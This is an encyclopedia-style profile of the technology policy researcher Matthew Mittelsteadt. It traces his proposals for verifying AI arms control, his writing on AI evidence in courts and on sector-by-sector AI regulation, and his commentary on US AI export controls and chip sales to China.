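# Matthew Mittelsteadt: career and writing on technology policy

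## Education, career and early work on AI arms control

Matthew Mittelsteadt is an American researcher on artificial intelligence (AI) and cybersecurity policy. As of December 2026, he is a senior researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a nonpartisan think tank that works on the security and governance of advanced AI. Over about six years, he has written on how countries could verify an AI arms control treaty and on regulating AI through the agencies that already oversee each field where it is used. He has also written on American export controls, state AI laws, and defence against cyberattacks that AI systems carry out largely by themselves.

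His IAPS profile lists him on its Frontier Security team. The profile is undated, but he co-wrote the launch post of the team's newsletter, *The Attack Surface* (2026), on 21 May 2026, and that month he was a research lead on an IAPS report (Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2026). The newsletter's copyright line still had his name in August.

### Education and posts

Mittelsteadt earned a BA in economics and Russian studies at St. Olaf College in Minnesota. He worked in healthcare information technology in the private sector, and he earned a Master of Public Administration at Syracuse University and an MS in cybersecurity at New York University. His byline on *Human-Machine Teaming*, an article for Syracuse's law school, includes "G'20", the university's shorthand for a 2020 graduate degree. His employers' profiles give no dates for the other degrees or the healthcare job.

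By February 2021 he was an AI policy fellow at Syracuse's Institute for Security Policy and Law and a guest lecturer at its College of Law. He then moved to the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University in Virginia, where he wrote mostly about regulating AI sector by sector. His profiles don't give a starting date, and they differ on his role. The Mercatus Center lists him as a former research fellow and "technologist" for its AI and Progress program. The Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank, calls him a senior research fellow and director of the AI and Progress Project, and IAPS says he co-founded the project. A promotion would explain the differences, but the Mercatus page dates from after he left and still gives the most junior title.

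The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, announced his appointment as a technology policy research fellow on 20 February 2025. While there, he commented on export licences and state AI laws. He had moved to IAPS by the spring of 2026, but neither profile gives the exact date.

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled technology abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the licensing system. Disputes over AI exports focus on AI chips, the specialised processors on which AI systems train and run, and model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights file and enough chips can run the model without its maker's help.

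### Inspecting a weapon for AI

At Syracuse, Mittelsteadt joined a project led by the former judge James E. Baker and the law professor Laurie Hobart, with a grant from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Its central question, which came from Baker's book *The Centaur's Dilemma*, was which part of a decision a machine should make and which part people should keep. This is a dilemma because the more control people keep when they use the machine, the less they gain from its speed.

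Many proposals for AI arms control would reserve the decision to use force for a human, but a state that accepts such a rule needs a way to check that its rivals obey it. Mittelsteadt said at the time that many people had called for controls on AI but nobody had explained how to enforce them. He addressed this problem in *AI Verification: Mechanisms to Ensure AI Arms Control Compliance*, a CSET issue brief published in February 2021. He defined AI verification as the process of determining whether countries' AI systems comply with treaty obligations, then narrowed the task to establishing whether machines such as military drones contain AI and which functions that AI could control.

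Older arms control treaties could rely on physical measurements. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, for example, inspectors could tell one type of missile from another by the neutrons it emitted. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that trained experts on either side can repeat such a measurement and agree on the result, and that AI has no counterpart to it. Mittelsteadt gave three reasons why software is harder to verify. Machine learning produces algorithms that even good engineers cannot read. A running algorithm leaves no visible mark, and no standard list of parts reveals its presence. States also guard their AI closely and are reluctant to show it to anyone.

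Mittelsteadt's main idea was that inspectors could check some of a weapon's subsystems without examining the rest. Experts had mostly assumed that an inspector would need to see all of a weapon's code, since any unexamined code could hide a program that fires the weapon. But a drone consists of subsystems (navigation, communications, targeting, firing), each with its own software, and a treaty about the use of force would cover only some of them. He proposed that states divide each weapon into "verification zones" and "quarantine zones". Verification zones would hold the subsystems that AI must not control, and inspectors could open these. Quarantine zones would hold everything secret, including the operating system, and inspectors would stay out of them but presume that they contain AI.

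For a drone, the parties might agree that weapons release is a verification zone and fuel management is not. The inspector examines the release subsystem for AI, then traces where its commands come from. If any command can arrive from a quarantine zone, the drone fails, because an AI might have sent it. The drone passes if commands can come only from another open zone and the inspector can trace them back to a human operator. To keep the zones apart, engineers can leave out the wiring between them or build what Mittelsteadt called a verification checkpoint, a short piece of software that checks every instruction and blocks unauthorised senders. A more permissive "centaur checkpoint" could let a navigation AI send target coordinates to the weapon but not the order to fire.

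He acknowledged the drawbacks. Existing weapons are too interconnected to divide neatly into zones, so states would have to build the zones into new designs over many years. Routing all commands through one point may slow the weapon down, and opening part of it to outsiders gives hackers something to exploit. The design is also limited because the inspector learns where the order to fire came from but not how much thought went into it, so an operator who approves every target an AI suggests would pass inspection.

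Mittelsteadt suggested inspecting the chips when a state was unwilling to show any code. AI programs do huge numbers of simple multiplications, and AI chips suit this work because they run many calculations in parallel, round numbers more coarsely, and keep memory physically close to the processor. He cited a McKinsey forecast that application-specific chips would make up 70 percent of the chips in AI systems within about five years, and reasoned that an inspector could soon identify most AI-equipped machines by opening the case. A weapons subsystem with no AI chip and no connection to one would probably not be controlled by AI.

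The chip check is not conclusive, because an ordinary processor can also run AI, only more slowly, and Mittelsteadt conceded that one may be enough for small drones. He thought this gap tolerable because a military that pays millions for an autonomous vehicle will want the fastest chips, and a machine too slow to react is not much of a threat. That reasoning suits large aircraft better than cheap drones used in large numbers, and Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, chose swarms of small anti-personnel drones as their example of what states might want to limit. They suggested prohibiting all armed drones below a certain size, whether or not they use AI, as Cold War treaties banned whole classes of missile because nobody could easily check which ones carried nuclear warheads. Mittelsteadt himself recommended the chip check only as a first pass, to pick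 out machines that need a closer look.

### After the inspectors leave

Much of the brief is about the problem that a country can load new software onto a drone in minutes, while rebuilding a missile force takes far longer.

Its most developed remedy is cryptographic hashing. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of characters. The same input always gives the same string, changing a single letter of the input gives a completely different string, and nobody can work out the input from the string. Mittelsteadt's example was the King James text of Genesis, whose 39,808 words are reduced to 64 characters by a common function called SHA-256. An inspector who has approved a drone's code would hash it, keep the string, and hash the code again at the next visit. If the strings differ, someone has changed the software. The state gives away no secrets, because the string reveals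 nothing about the code. Mittelsteadt also imagined a device on board the drone that would periodically compute the hash and broadcast it.

He discussed one weakness, that someone might break the hash function, which he rightly thought very unlikely for the best ones. Two other problems matter more. First, a changed hash shows that the code is different but not whether the change was innocent, and militaries patch software constantly. Lamberth and Scharre warned that a routine update on the eve of a war could set off the alarm and persuade the other side that its rival was cheating. Second, the on-board device would have to read the code that the drone actually runs, and an owner intent on cheating would try to feed it a clean copy.

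Obfuscation is a second way to protect a record of approved code. It scrambles a program so that people cannot read it but a computer can still run it. Inspectors could keep the scrambled version and compare it with what they find later. Mittelsteadt ranked obfuscation below hashing. DARPA, the US military's research agency, estimated that an attacker could undo the best techniques of the time in about a day. Even well-scrambled code would let an outsider learn a weapon's functions and probe it for flaws.

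His most unusual proposal uses Van Eck radiation, the faint electromagnetic signals that unshielded electronics emit as they process code. Spies have long struggled to reconstruct data from these signals because a busy computer emits a jumble of them, which Mittelsteadt saw as an advantage. A sensor fixed to an approved drone would first record the normal pattern of emissions, then alert inspectors when an unfamiliar one appeared, without anyone reading the code. In DARPA-funded research that he cited, engineers had used nearly the same method to detect malware more than 99 percent of the time.

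From this he concluded that inspectors could detect cheating "with certainty beyond a reasonable doubt". The experiment does not support that conclusion, because it tested for malware rather than for a change in what an AI controls. He also listed many open problems himself, including that circuits emit differently as they age, power lines and radar jammers interfere, and a learning system may alter its own behaviour without tampering. Elsewhere he was more careful, describing the brief as "a list of possibilities, not answers" and asking for engineering research on both the sensor and the zones. He did not expect any mechanism to stop a determined cheat. He borrowed a standard from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defence, that a state should discover a militarily significant violation in time to respond and so deny the cheat its benefit. A check that falls short of this standard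 still does some good if it leaves a would-be cheat unsure of escaping notice.

Later researchers have mostly agreed with him about the problem but been less hopeful about inspecting weapons. Lamberth and Scharre cited the brief, including for the idea of storing approved code in hardware that nobody can rewrite, but judged intrusive inspection "a weak option" until someone solves the problem of quick updates. The physicist Jürgen Altmann went further in *Verification Is Possible* (2024), arguing that it is practically impossible to confirm in advance that an armed drone cannot attack by itself, since armed forces would refuse to show the software and could replace it afterwards.

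Altmann's alternative, which he and Mark Gubrud first put forward in 2013, also relies on hashing, but of records instead of code. Each time a remotely operated weapon attacks, its owner stores what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands and the time. A treaty organisation receives only the hashes. Months later it can ask for the original records of selected attacks and check that they match the hashes. This avoids the update problem, because a record of a past event has no reason to change, and it gives some evidence of what the operator did as well as where the order came from. But Altmann allows for a wait of up to about a year, by which time a war may be over, so his scheme would often fail the Nitze test that Mittelsteadt set.

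Since 2025, much of the research on verification has shifted from weapons to data centres. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board, names computing power as one of the most promising things to verify. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from Oxford, concludes that checking AI development in data centres could be possible within a few years, given serious effort, but that detailed rules for AI in weapons face severe political obstacles. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is slightly more optimistic about military inspections. It estimates that inspections of weapons production sites are two to four years away, with a lack of political will and the loss of privacy as the likely barriers. Inspectors could start visiting data centres now, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*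 (2026) warns that visits take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

Mittelsteadt's idea of looking for chips therefore remains relevant, though in data centers rather than inside drones. His attempt to reconcile inspection with secrecy has proved harder to build on. A recent essay in War on the Rocks argues that stronger AI verification tends to weaken secrecy, since every extra measure of assurance may expose something valuable. The zones involve the same trade-off, because an inspector has to treat any part of a drone that its owner hides as suspect.

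### AI in court

*AI for Judges*, the other main product of the Syracuse project, applied the question of human control to the courts. CSET published the paper, by Baker, Hobart and Mittelsteadt, in December 2021. The three wrote that AI might well be ungovernable through a single law or case. Because AI is a collection of technologies, they argued, courts will have to address it one application at a time. Later, at Mercatus, Mittelsteadt made a similar argument about regulators.

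They suggest that a judge begin with three questions about any use of AI. Did the agency or company have the authority to act as it did, and did it stay within its limits? What process did the law require, and did anyone follow it? Is the use consistent with constitutional values? These are ordinary legal questions. For example, the FBI searched federal and state databases with its facial recognition algorithm more than 390,000 times between 2011 and 2019, and a judge can ask about the authority for such a search without knowing how a neural network works.

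Judges need to know more about AI when its output is offered as evidence. Under the federal rules, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact more or less probable, and since most AI tools estimate probabilities, nearly all their output will qualify. Baker and colleagues expect the main dispute to be over reliability. A judge may exclude relevant evidence that is likely to mislead a jury, and jurors may trust a number because a computer produced it. Another rule admits machine-generated records if a qualified person certifies that the process gives accurate results, but it is unclear whether that person should be the software engineer, the data engineer or the chief executive. In a criminal trial, the defendant may also claim the right to cross-examine a witness against them under the Supreme Court's 2004 decision in *Crawford*, and it is unclear whether the witness is the program or the person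 who wrote it. Many systems keep changing as they process new data, so a court may have to reconsider a tool it has already accepted, much as an arms inspector would have to inspect a drone again.

The authors thought judges should work out the answers by developing a common law of AI case by case. In a later guide, *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence for Federal Judges*, the same three turned their advice into a checklist. A judge should know how AI figures in the case, whether the fact finder understands its strengths and its risks, such as bias, and whether the output is authentic, relevant and reliable enough to admit. For judges who use AI themselves, the last item is whether an algorithm, a person or some mixture of the two made the judicial decision.

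## Mercatus: regulating AI by sector and use

At the Mercatus Center, Mittelsteadt argued that governments should write rules for particular uses of AI and let the agencies that already oversee those uses enforce them. He, Baker and Hobart had recommended the same one-application-at-a-time approach for the courts. Mittelsteadt also wanted government to help AI spread through the economy, a process he called diffusion. He made these arguments between early 2023 and early 2025 in a primer, three policy briefs, comments to federal agencies and a good deal of journalism.

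### The primer and the case for sectoral rules

Mercatus published the primer in February 2023 and a revised edition, Mittelsteadt's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), in October 2024. He wrote it to teach officials how AI works. He described AI as the goal of building something intelligent, which engineers pursue with a changing set of tools. Data, microchips and algorithms each have a chapter with a basic part and a deeper one. He hoped officials would read the deeper parts. They still would not be able to program a neural network, but they would know how one works and could question the engineers who advise them.

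Mittelsteadt wanted AI expertise spread across government, and he illustrated the need with the image generators that arrived in the summer of 2022. Engineers had trained these systems on artists' work from the web, often without consent, and the software could then imitate an individual artist's style. When interviewed late that year, a member of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force, which Mittelsteadt called the country's top AI advisory panel, had not heard of the problem. Mittelsteadt blamed the panel's membership, almost all of them computer scientists, though one interview is weak evidence about a whole task force. The primer lists uses of AI in all 15 federal departments, from food safety at Agriculture to wildlife analysis at Interior.

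The revised edition keeps the seven chapters and the argument. Most of the changes are to the examples and the tone. The first edition opened with Alexa and Siri, the second with ChatGPT. In 2023, Mittelsteadt conceded that critics who thought AI lacked real intelligence "could very well be correct". By 2024 he said only that there was room for debate. He also noted that general-purpose systems were emerging but most systems in use still did one narrow job. The case for regulating AI by its use is strongest if most systems remain narrow.

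He made this case most briefly in a comment to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law and was studying cloud computing. In *Comments Urging a Sectoral Approach to AI and Cloud Services Competition*, Mittelsteadt and his Mercatus colleague Brent Skorup (2023) asked the FTC to examine specific uses of AI instead of AI in general. They argued that the definition of AI keeps changing, so a law about "AI" would lead to endless disputes over its scope. A 2008 magazine article, for example, had counted robot vacuum cleaners, the Windows Vista operating system and Marriott's hotel booking software as AI. They added that how much a flaw matters depends on the use. Racial bias, for example, is critical in airport facial recognition but irrelevant to software that balances the load on a power grid.

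The point about bias is the better of the two. Congress wrote a definition of AI into law in 2020, as the primer mentions, even though such definitions go out of date. The existing laws that Mittelsteadt and Skorup preferred are also less sectoral than their paper's title suggests, since antitrust, product liability and the common law apply to every industry. Their real objection was to laws written specifically for AI.

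### What counts as critical infrastructure

In *Critical Risks*, a policy brief from March 2024, Mittelsteadt accepted that government action on AI in power grids, water systems and pipelines was likely and even warranted. Hackers had locked the Colonial Pipeline's billing systems in 2021, which led to petrol queues and higher prices, and AI would bring weaknesses of its own. For instance, an attacker can corrupt a model's training data, and the owner may then have to retrain the model at great expense.

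Mittelsteadt objected to how broadly the law defines critical infrastructure. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 defines it as systems so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health. The act sets no limit on what qualifies, and a 2013 presidential directive lists 16 sectors. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal agency responsible for protecting them, includes makers of perfume and vehicle paint under chemicals, and casinos, hotels and the country's 2.1 million office buildings and shopping centres under commercial facilities. Mittelsteadt added up official figures for chemicals, commercial facilities and healthcare and concluded that these three sectors alone produce more than half of GDP. He may have counted some businesses twice, but the category is clearly much wider than the grids and pipelines that politicians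 usually have in mind.

The sectors were defined this broadly because, after the attacks of September 2001, the government wanted as many industries as possible to share information about threats, and including a perfume maker in that exchange has little downside. The breadth became a problem when Congress attached legal duties to the same sectors. A 2022 law gave CISA the power to demand reports of cyber incidents from any business in the 16 sectors, and two years later companies still did not know which of them would have to report.

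Mittelsteadt then examined a 2023 AI bill from Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar that most people considered light-touch. It would have let the Commerce Department enforce standards for AI that significantly affects the "direct management and operation" of critical infrastructure. Ride-sharing belongs to the transportation sector, so he reasoned that the bill would cover a driverless Lyft. He thought it would also cover the software that cools a data centre, and probably factory automation, medical equipment and city buses. He argued that companies unsure whether the bill applied to them would put off using AI, and that officials with half the economy to oversee might pursue their own pet issues and neglect the grid.

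He wanted Congress to put a much shorter list into law first. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created, had proposed a category of "systemically important" infrastructure in 2020, and the research organisation RAND had turned its criteria into formulas. CISA was considering a similar list on its own authority, but Mittelsteadt expected an agency's list to grow again over time. A shorter list would fix most of the problems he described, but Congress would still have to decide how far up the supply chain to go, since an AI model that many power companies depend on may matter more than any one of the companies.

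### AI inside government

Mittelsteadt thought that when the government itself uses AI, the people closest to the work should judge the risk. His example in *Lost in (Machine) Translation* (September 2024) was a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies. By his count, it set 15 new requirements for most agencies with AI systems. The requirements applied to live machine translation whenever no competent interpreter was present and the conversation directly informed an agency's decision. Even after an agency approved a system, an interpreter had to monitor it continuously.

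He objected that for many people the alternative to machine translation is no translation. About 6.7 million adult citizens have limited English. The federal workers' compensation office regularly deals with speakers of nine languages, yet had translated little beyond a few brochures. After Hurricane María in 2017, the federal emergency agency had too few Spanish-speaking staff in Puerto Rico. The US Commission on Civil Rights found that Spanish-speaking Puerto Ricans received disproportionately less recovery aid than English speakers on the mainland. A rule based only on machine errors leaves out the harm people suffer when they get no translation.

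That is a fair criticism, but his evidence that machines can fill the gap is weaker. His main support was a 2020 study in which software beat human translators at preserving the meaning of news articles translated from English into Czech. Translating a live conversation about someone's benefits, the kind OMB wrote its rule for, is a different task. A claimant who speaks no English is also unlikely to notice a mistranslation that costs them money.

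Mittelsteadt proposed instead that each agency manage the risk itself. OMB would still require every agency to have an AI officer and an AI plan, but would otherwise offer voluntary guidance, share threat analysis and help agencies learn from each other. Agencies would also give their staff secure tools and training, because employees were likely to use AI at work regardless of the rules. He admitted that this would lead to some mistakes. He later wrote about the subject in a National Review article titled *To Rethink Government, DOGE Must Unshackle AI Within Government*. DOGE was the Department of Government Efficiency, the second Trump administration's cost-cutting project.

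### Helping AI spread

Mittelsteadt argued most fully for diffusion in *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race*, a 2023 essay for Noema magazine written with Jordan Schneider, founder of the ChinaTalk podcast and newsletter. They doubted that the United States could keep its technical lead, because Chinese companies could hire American-trained researchers, steal models, build on open-source work and get around the limits on chip exports. They argued that a country would gain more by putting AI to use widely, writing that "Diffusion, not development, is the bottleneck for success". Their precedent was electricity, which took more than five decades to transform manufacturing because factories needed new layouts and workers needed new skills.

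They wanted agencies to work out how existing laws apply to AI and to compile the results in a "regulatory map", so that companies would know which rules applied to them. They also wanted agencies to change procedures that do not suit AI. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, traditionally approves a medical device once, on the assumption that its design will stay the same, but developers update AI software constantly. The FDA had proposed approving the companies that make such software instead of each product.

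Schneider and Mittelsteadt opposed licences for AI, but the evidence they cited against them is a poor fit because it concerns licences to practise an occupation, such as hairdressing. A Treasury report found that most research does not show that such licensing improves quality or safety, and Mercatus research found that it reduces the supply of labour and raises prices. Licensing a few companies that build very powerful models is a different proposal and might have quite different benefits and drawbacks.

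They did support some safety measures, partly because they feared that a public backlash would produce worse rules. They proposed that companies disclose their training data and the foundation models (large models, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks) behind their products. CISA could then flag models with known security flaws. They also suggested public research on watermarks that identify AI output and restrictions on AI-generated content in political advertisements.

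A year later, Mittelsteadt and Dean W. Ball, another Mercatus scholar, turned these ideas into a federal agenda in the brief *Shaping the AI Revolution* (2024). Its four principles are that government should make its agencies quick to adapt, try engineering solutions before new rules, favour diffusion, and regulate conduct instead of models. Fraud and theft have been crimes for centuries while the means of committing them have changed, so a law against the conduct lasts longer than a law about the technology. The Federal Communications Commission had already shown how this could work by ruling that an existing law on robocalls also covers AI-generated voices.

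The brief offers 11 policy options. The first few, including the regulatory map, are meant to clarify the law. Mittelsteadt knew that agencies might ignore such a request, since a 2020 executive order had asked them to identify their authority over AI and only 12 percent had complied. He blamed the timing, just before a change of president, and the failure to make anyone responsible. He wanted OMB to coordinate the work, and Congress to require it if the agencies failed again.

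Mittelsteadt proposed a good deal of public spending for a scholar at a market-oriented centre. He wanted more staff for the National Vulnerability Database, a federal catalogue of software flaws, which had fallen behind, and for CISA's effort to track which open-source components are in wide use. He also wanted Congress to fund scholarships for AI students who then work for the government, as well as forensic tools that detect AI-generated content or trace a product back to its foundation model. He proposed regular surveys of how far AI had spread, and wanted the government's AI Safety Institute to study particular threats, such as AI-related cyberattacks.

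### Newsletter and press

Mittelsteadt edited and published *Digital Spirits*, a Substack newsletter, in association with Mercatus. Its entry in the Sidestack directory gives its aim as "Exploring a Liberal framework to guide AI policy", and his author note makes clear that he meant classical liberalism. He used the newsletter to comment on bills in Congress. His subjects in 2024 included a Senate framework for mitigating extreme AI risks, several Senate bills, and legislation on the AI Safety Institute. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, compared two bills from that year that would have established such an institute in law. In an agenda that October, Mittelsteadt proposed that Congress empower the institute to conduct surveys and studies, but he did not propose giving it power to approve or block models.

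His Mercatus profile lists articles in The Hill on deepfakes and Chinese AI, and an earlier version also lists pieces in City Journal and Discourse. He discussed GPT-4 on the podcast ChinaTalk and appeared on another, Free the Economy. On the radio station WTIC, he talked about a robocall that faked President Biden's voice. He also joined Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, which later employed him, on *Can Congress Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, an episode of Cato's daily podcast. According to Mercatus, the New York Times, Bloomberg, Foreign Policy and Politico cited his work. George Mason University reported that he spoke to Politico about the lack of AI regulation.

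### Risks that no single agency owns

Regulating AI by its use works well when a system has one use. The FDA, for example, can assess software that reads X-rays. It is much less clear which agency should be responsible for a general-purpose model that hospitals, banks and hackers may all use.

Regulating AI by sector is difficult partly because flaws can spread across sectors. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that only a handful of companies build the foundation models on which other sectors depend, so a vulnerability in one model can pass into software built on it. A bank regulator may find the flaw in a bank's product but have no authority over the company that made the model. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, took account of this problem in *Requisites for AI Accountability*, which combines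 sector-specific accountability with capacity that works across sectors. NTIA also found good reasons to hold developers accountable, since they make the critical early decisions about a model. Mittelsteadt had urged a sectoral approach in his public comment on AI accountability, and NTIA's position only partly matches his.

He was aware of this problem and warned in *Critical Risks* that weaknesses in a general-purpose model can pass to the systems developers adapt from it, which could create "systemic insecurities". The disclosure he and Schneider proposed would help CISA find such weaknesses in any sector, and his forensic tools would help investigators trace them to their source. He also intended the regulatory map to show Congress where no agency had authority. But he did not propose giving any agency the power to make a developer fix a shared weakness.

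Concerns about misuse are harder for him to answer. If a model can help someone break into computers or make a dangerous pathogen, the risk exists as soon as the model is available, whether or not anyone uses it in a regulated industry. His closest reply is that government should regulate conduct. Hacking is illegal whatever tools the hacker uses, and government can make society less vulnerable by investing in defences. This is a good answer for fraud, where each crime does limited harm and the police can act afterwards, but it is less convincing for a rare catastrophe or an attacker in a country that will not prosecute.

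Mittelsteadt also argued that developers cannot certify a model as free of risk before release, because laboratory testing has limits. He was right, but a government could still require tests that catch some of the dangers. Regulators require drug trials, for example, even though the trials do not prove that a medicine is harmless.

Ball, his collaborator on the 2024 agenda, has since returned to the same problem in a post about the tension between a strong case against broad advance regulation and the risks that highly capable systems may pose in cyber operations and biosecurity. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) discusses the post and proposes asking where a risk attaches and whether a rule targets that point. Mittelsteadt's Mercatus work addresses risks from particular uses in detail, but addresses risks from the model itself much less fully.

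## Export controls and state AI laws in 2025

The Cato Institute announced Mittelsteadt's appointment about five weeks after the Biden administration published its broadest limits yet on AI exports. At Mercatus, he had argued that the United States would gain more from using AI widely than from trying to keep a technical lead. At Cato, he applied the same view to federal controls on AI exports and to the growing number of state AI laws. He did not oppose every control. Three days after the 2024 election, he had warned in Digital Spirits about "excessive tariffs and export controls", and by the end of 2025 he was criticising the Trump administration for being too lax with China.

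### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, and gave companies until 15 May to comply. Earlier rules had required licences for advanced AI chips going to China, other countries under an American arms embargo and, from 2023, parts of the Middle East and Central Asia. BIS extended the requirement to the whole world but exempted many sales, depending on the destination.

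Eighteen close allies, including Britain and Japan, could buy chips with almost no restrictions. China, Russia and the other embargoed countries remained cut off. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes the limits on quantity for the remaining 150 or so countries. A company in one of these countries could buy the equivalent of about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips a year without a licence. Each country could receive up to 50,000 between 2025 and 2027, or 100,000 if its government signed an agreement with Washington. Big American cloud companies could exceed these caps if they met strict security standards, but they could put no more than 7 percent of their AI computing power in any one of these countries.

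BIS also controlled model weights for the first time. It required licences for closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken more than 10^26 computational operations. Developers could not store such weights in an embargoed country. Elsewhere, they could export them only to companies headquartered in the favoured countries, and only under strict cybersecurity standards. Models that anyone can download were exempt. The AI researcher Lennart Heim pointed out in a podcast recorded that week that no public model had yet passed the threshold (Frazier, Heim and colleagues, 2025, *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule*).

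### The comment on model weights

Mittelsteadt's May 2025 comment to BIS is mainly about the rule's controls on model weights, although most of the public argument was about chips. In a statement released by the Cato Institute that month, he said many people had overlooked the controls on weights, even though they could hold back American AI companies abroad.

He argued first that the controls would leave developers with lasting uncertainty about what they could export. To show what a policy change can cost, he cited Nvidia's $5.5 billion loss on the H20, a chip it had designed for China, after the government restricted its sale. BIS, by contrast, said in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* that a three-year roadmap would make its policy predictable, but on the same page it declined to set chip allocations for later years because security needs and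 the industry kept changing.

Mittelsteadt also questioned the threshold itself, telling Reason for its article *Trump Is Repeating Biden's AI Mistakes* that a large amount of training does not in itself make a model intelligent or risky. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just given this view some support. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the other guest on Heim's podcast, cited reports that DeepSeek had trained its V3 model on about 2,000 Nvidia chips for roughly $6 million, far less than American companies were spending. But more computing power had generally produced better models, and officials can estimate it before anyone knows what a model can do. The threshold was a defensible rough way to decide which models need a closer look, but it was less suitable for deciding which countries could host them.

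The second argument was about the cost of deploying a model abroad. A company running a controlled model in a foreign data centre would have to meet American security standards there, and Mittelsteadt put the cost of audits at up to $367,000 a year. That is a small sum for a company that spends billions on data centres. Heim thought the big cloud companies already met most of the requirements and that smaller ones would struggle. The figure is therefore better evidence that the rule would protect large companies from competition than that it would keep American AI out of foreign markets.

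Mittelsteadt also warned that NATO countries outside the top tier, including Poland, Greece, Portugal and the three Baltic states, might have to defend their networks without advanced American models. The rule would not have cut them off completely because, as Heim explained, it controlled where chips and weights were kept and barely restricted remote access. A bank in Warsaw could still have used a model running in Germany. But a defence ministry might reasonably refuse to send details of its networks to another country, so Mittelsteadt's warning was serious for such users. The Carnegie Endowment, which supported the idea of country tiers, also wanted Poland, Portugal and much of Eastern Europe moved into the top tier.

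### The case for the rule

Supporters of the rule were mostly concerned that China could get around chip controls through other countries. When the United States restricts sales to one country, smugglers can buy through its neighbours. The Carnegie Endowment described how concern about chips reaching China led to controls on the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, after which smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia. It expected smugglers to move again if the United States added only the latest trouble spots to its list. Chinese companies can also rent computing power in data centres abroad instead of smuggling chips, so Heim argued that officials needed to know who was using the chips as well as where they were.

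The limits also gave Washington leverage. The United States had spent months negotiating conditions for a deal between Microsoft and G42, an Emirati AI company, and Egan said officials could not repeat that process for every sale. Publishing the conditions would show other governments how to get more chips. Heim and Egan still saw weaknesses in the scheme. Countries had no clear way to join the favoured group, and BIS was already short of money and staff.

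None of this answers Mittelsteadt's comment directly, because smuggling and leverage are mainly reasons to limit chips. The best reason to control weights is to prevent theft, since a rival could steal the result of years of work from a poorly protected data centre abroad. But Heim noted that thieves usually get in by hacking and that American data centres were vulnerable too. An export rule could not set security standards for data centres in the United States, where American companies trained and kept most of their models. Common security requirements for every data centre that holds such weights would have addressed the danger more directly than a list of countries.

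Mittelsteadt and other critics also feared losing foreign customers. Heim replied that China had little to sell them. He had found that only two of the roughly 250 models with listed hardware in a large database were trained on Huawei's AI chips. That was good evidence about chips in January 2025, but use of Chinese models has since grown. According to an article in Lawfare, Chinese open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves, grew from under 2 percent of traffic on the model marketplace OpenRouter in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. The Diffusion Rule cannot have caused this, since BIS never enforced it. The figures suggest that Mittelsteadt was right to worry about competition in models, because foreign customers had a Chinese alternative in models much sooner than in chips.

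### Withdrawal and what followed

BIS scrapped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* that BIS told its officers not to enforce any of the rule and promised a replacement. Mittelsteadt had called the rule an "immensely complicated bureaucratic mess" and its expected withdrawal "the right call". He had also asked whether the controls on models would go too, and BIS's instruction to its officers covered those controls.

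Mittelsteadt was less optimistic than other critics about what would come next. The administration seemed to want a separate deal with each government, and he warned in Reason's *What To Expect Now That Trump Has Scrapped Biden's Crippling AI Regulations* that this could produce "195 country-specific flavors of AI export controls". Companies would have to learn them all, and the Commerce Department would have to process the licences. The Carnegie Endowment shared his worry, predicting that officials would either get bogged down in negotiations or give away valuable technology for minor trade concessions. Mittelsteadt had objected to the Diffusion Rule partly because it was complex, but a single published rule was simpler than dozens of private deals.

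A year later, limits on foreign access to models returned in another form. The Trump administration directed the AI company Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Kerry (2026) in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*. Under the Diffusion Rule, companies would at least have known in advance which models were covered.

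### DeepSeek and the H200

In December 2025, Mittelsteadt opposed the Trump administration's decision to loosen export controls and let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. The decision came weeks after Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to automate most of a hacking campaign. In *Never let a Good Sputnik Moment go to Waste*, he wrote that the H200 was better than any Chinese AI chip and would help Chinese hackers train new models and run attacks on a much larger scale. He added that nobody would have proposed giving the Soviet Union rockets after Sputnik.

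He also mentioned that, on the day of the decision, a cybersecurity school at Beihang University with links to the Chinese military had invited bids to rent it H200 computing power. This shows that people close to the military wanted the chips, and suggests that they expected to find some already for rent despite the ban. Legal sales would still greatly increase the supply. BIS set the terms in January 2026, and CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) calculated that China could buy the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s, about twice its expected domestic production that year. Sellers had to certify that no military user would have access, but CNAS judged this almost impossible to enforce, because a Chinese buyer could pass the chips on or rent them out. Actual purchases could be much lower than the limit, since CNAS also reported that Chinese customs officials had told agents the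 chips could not enter the country.

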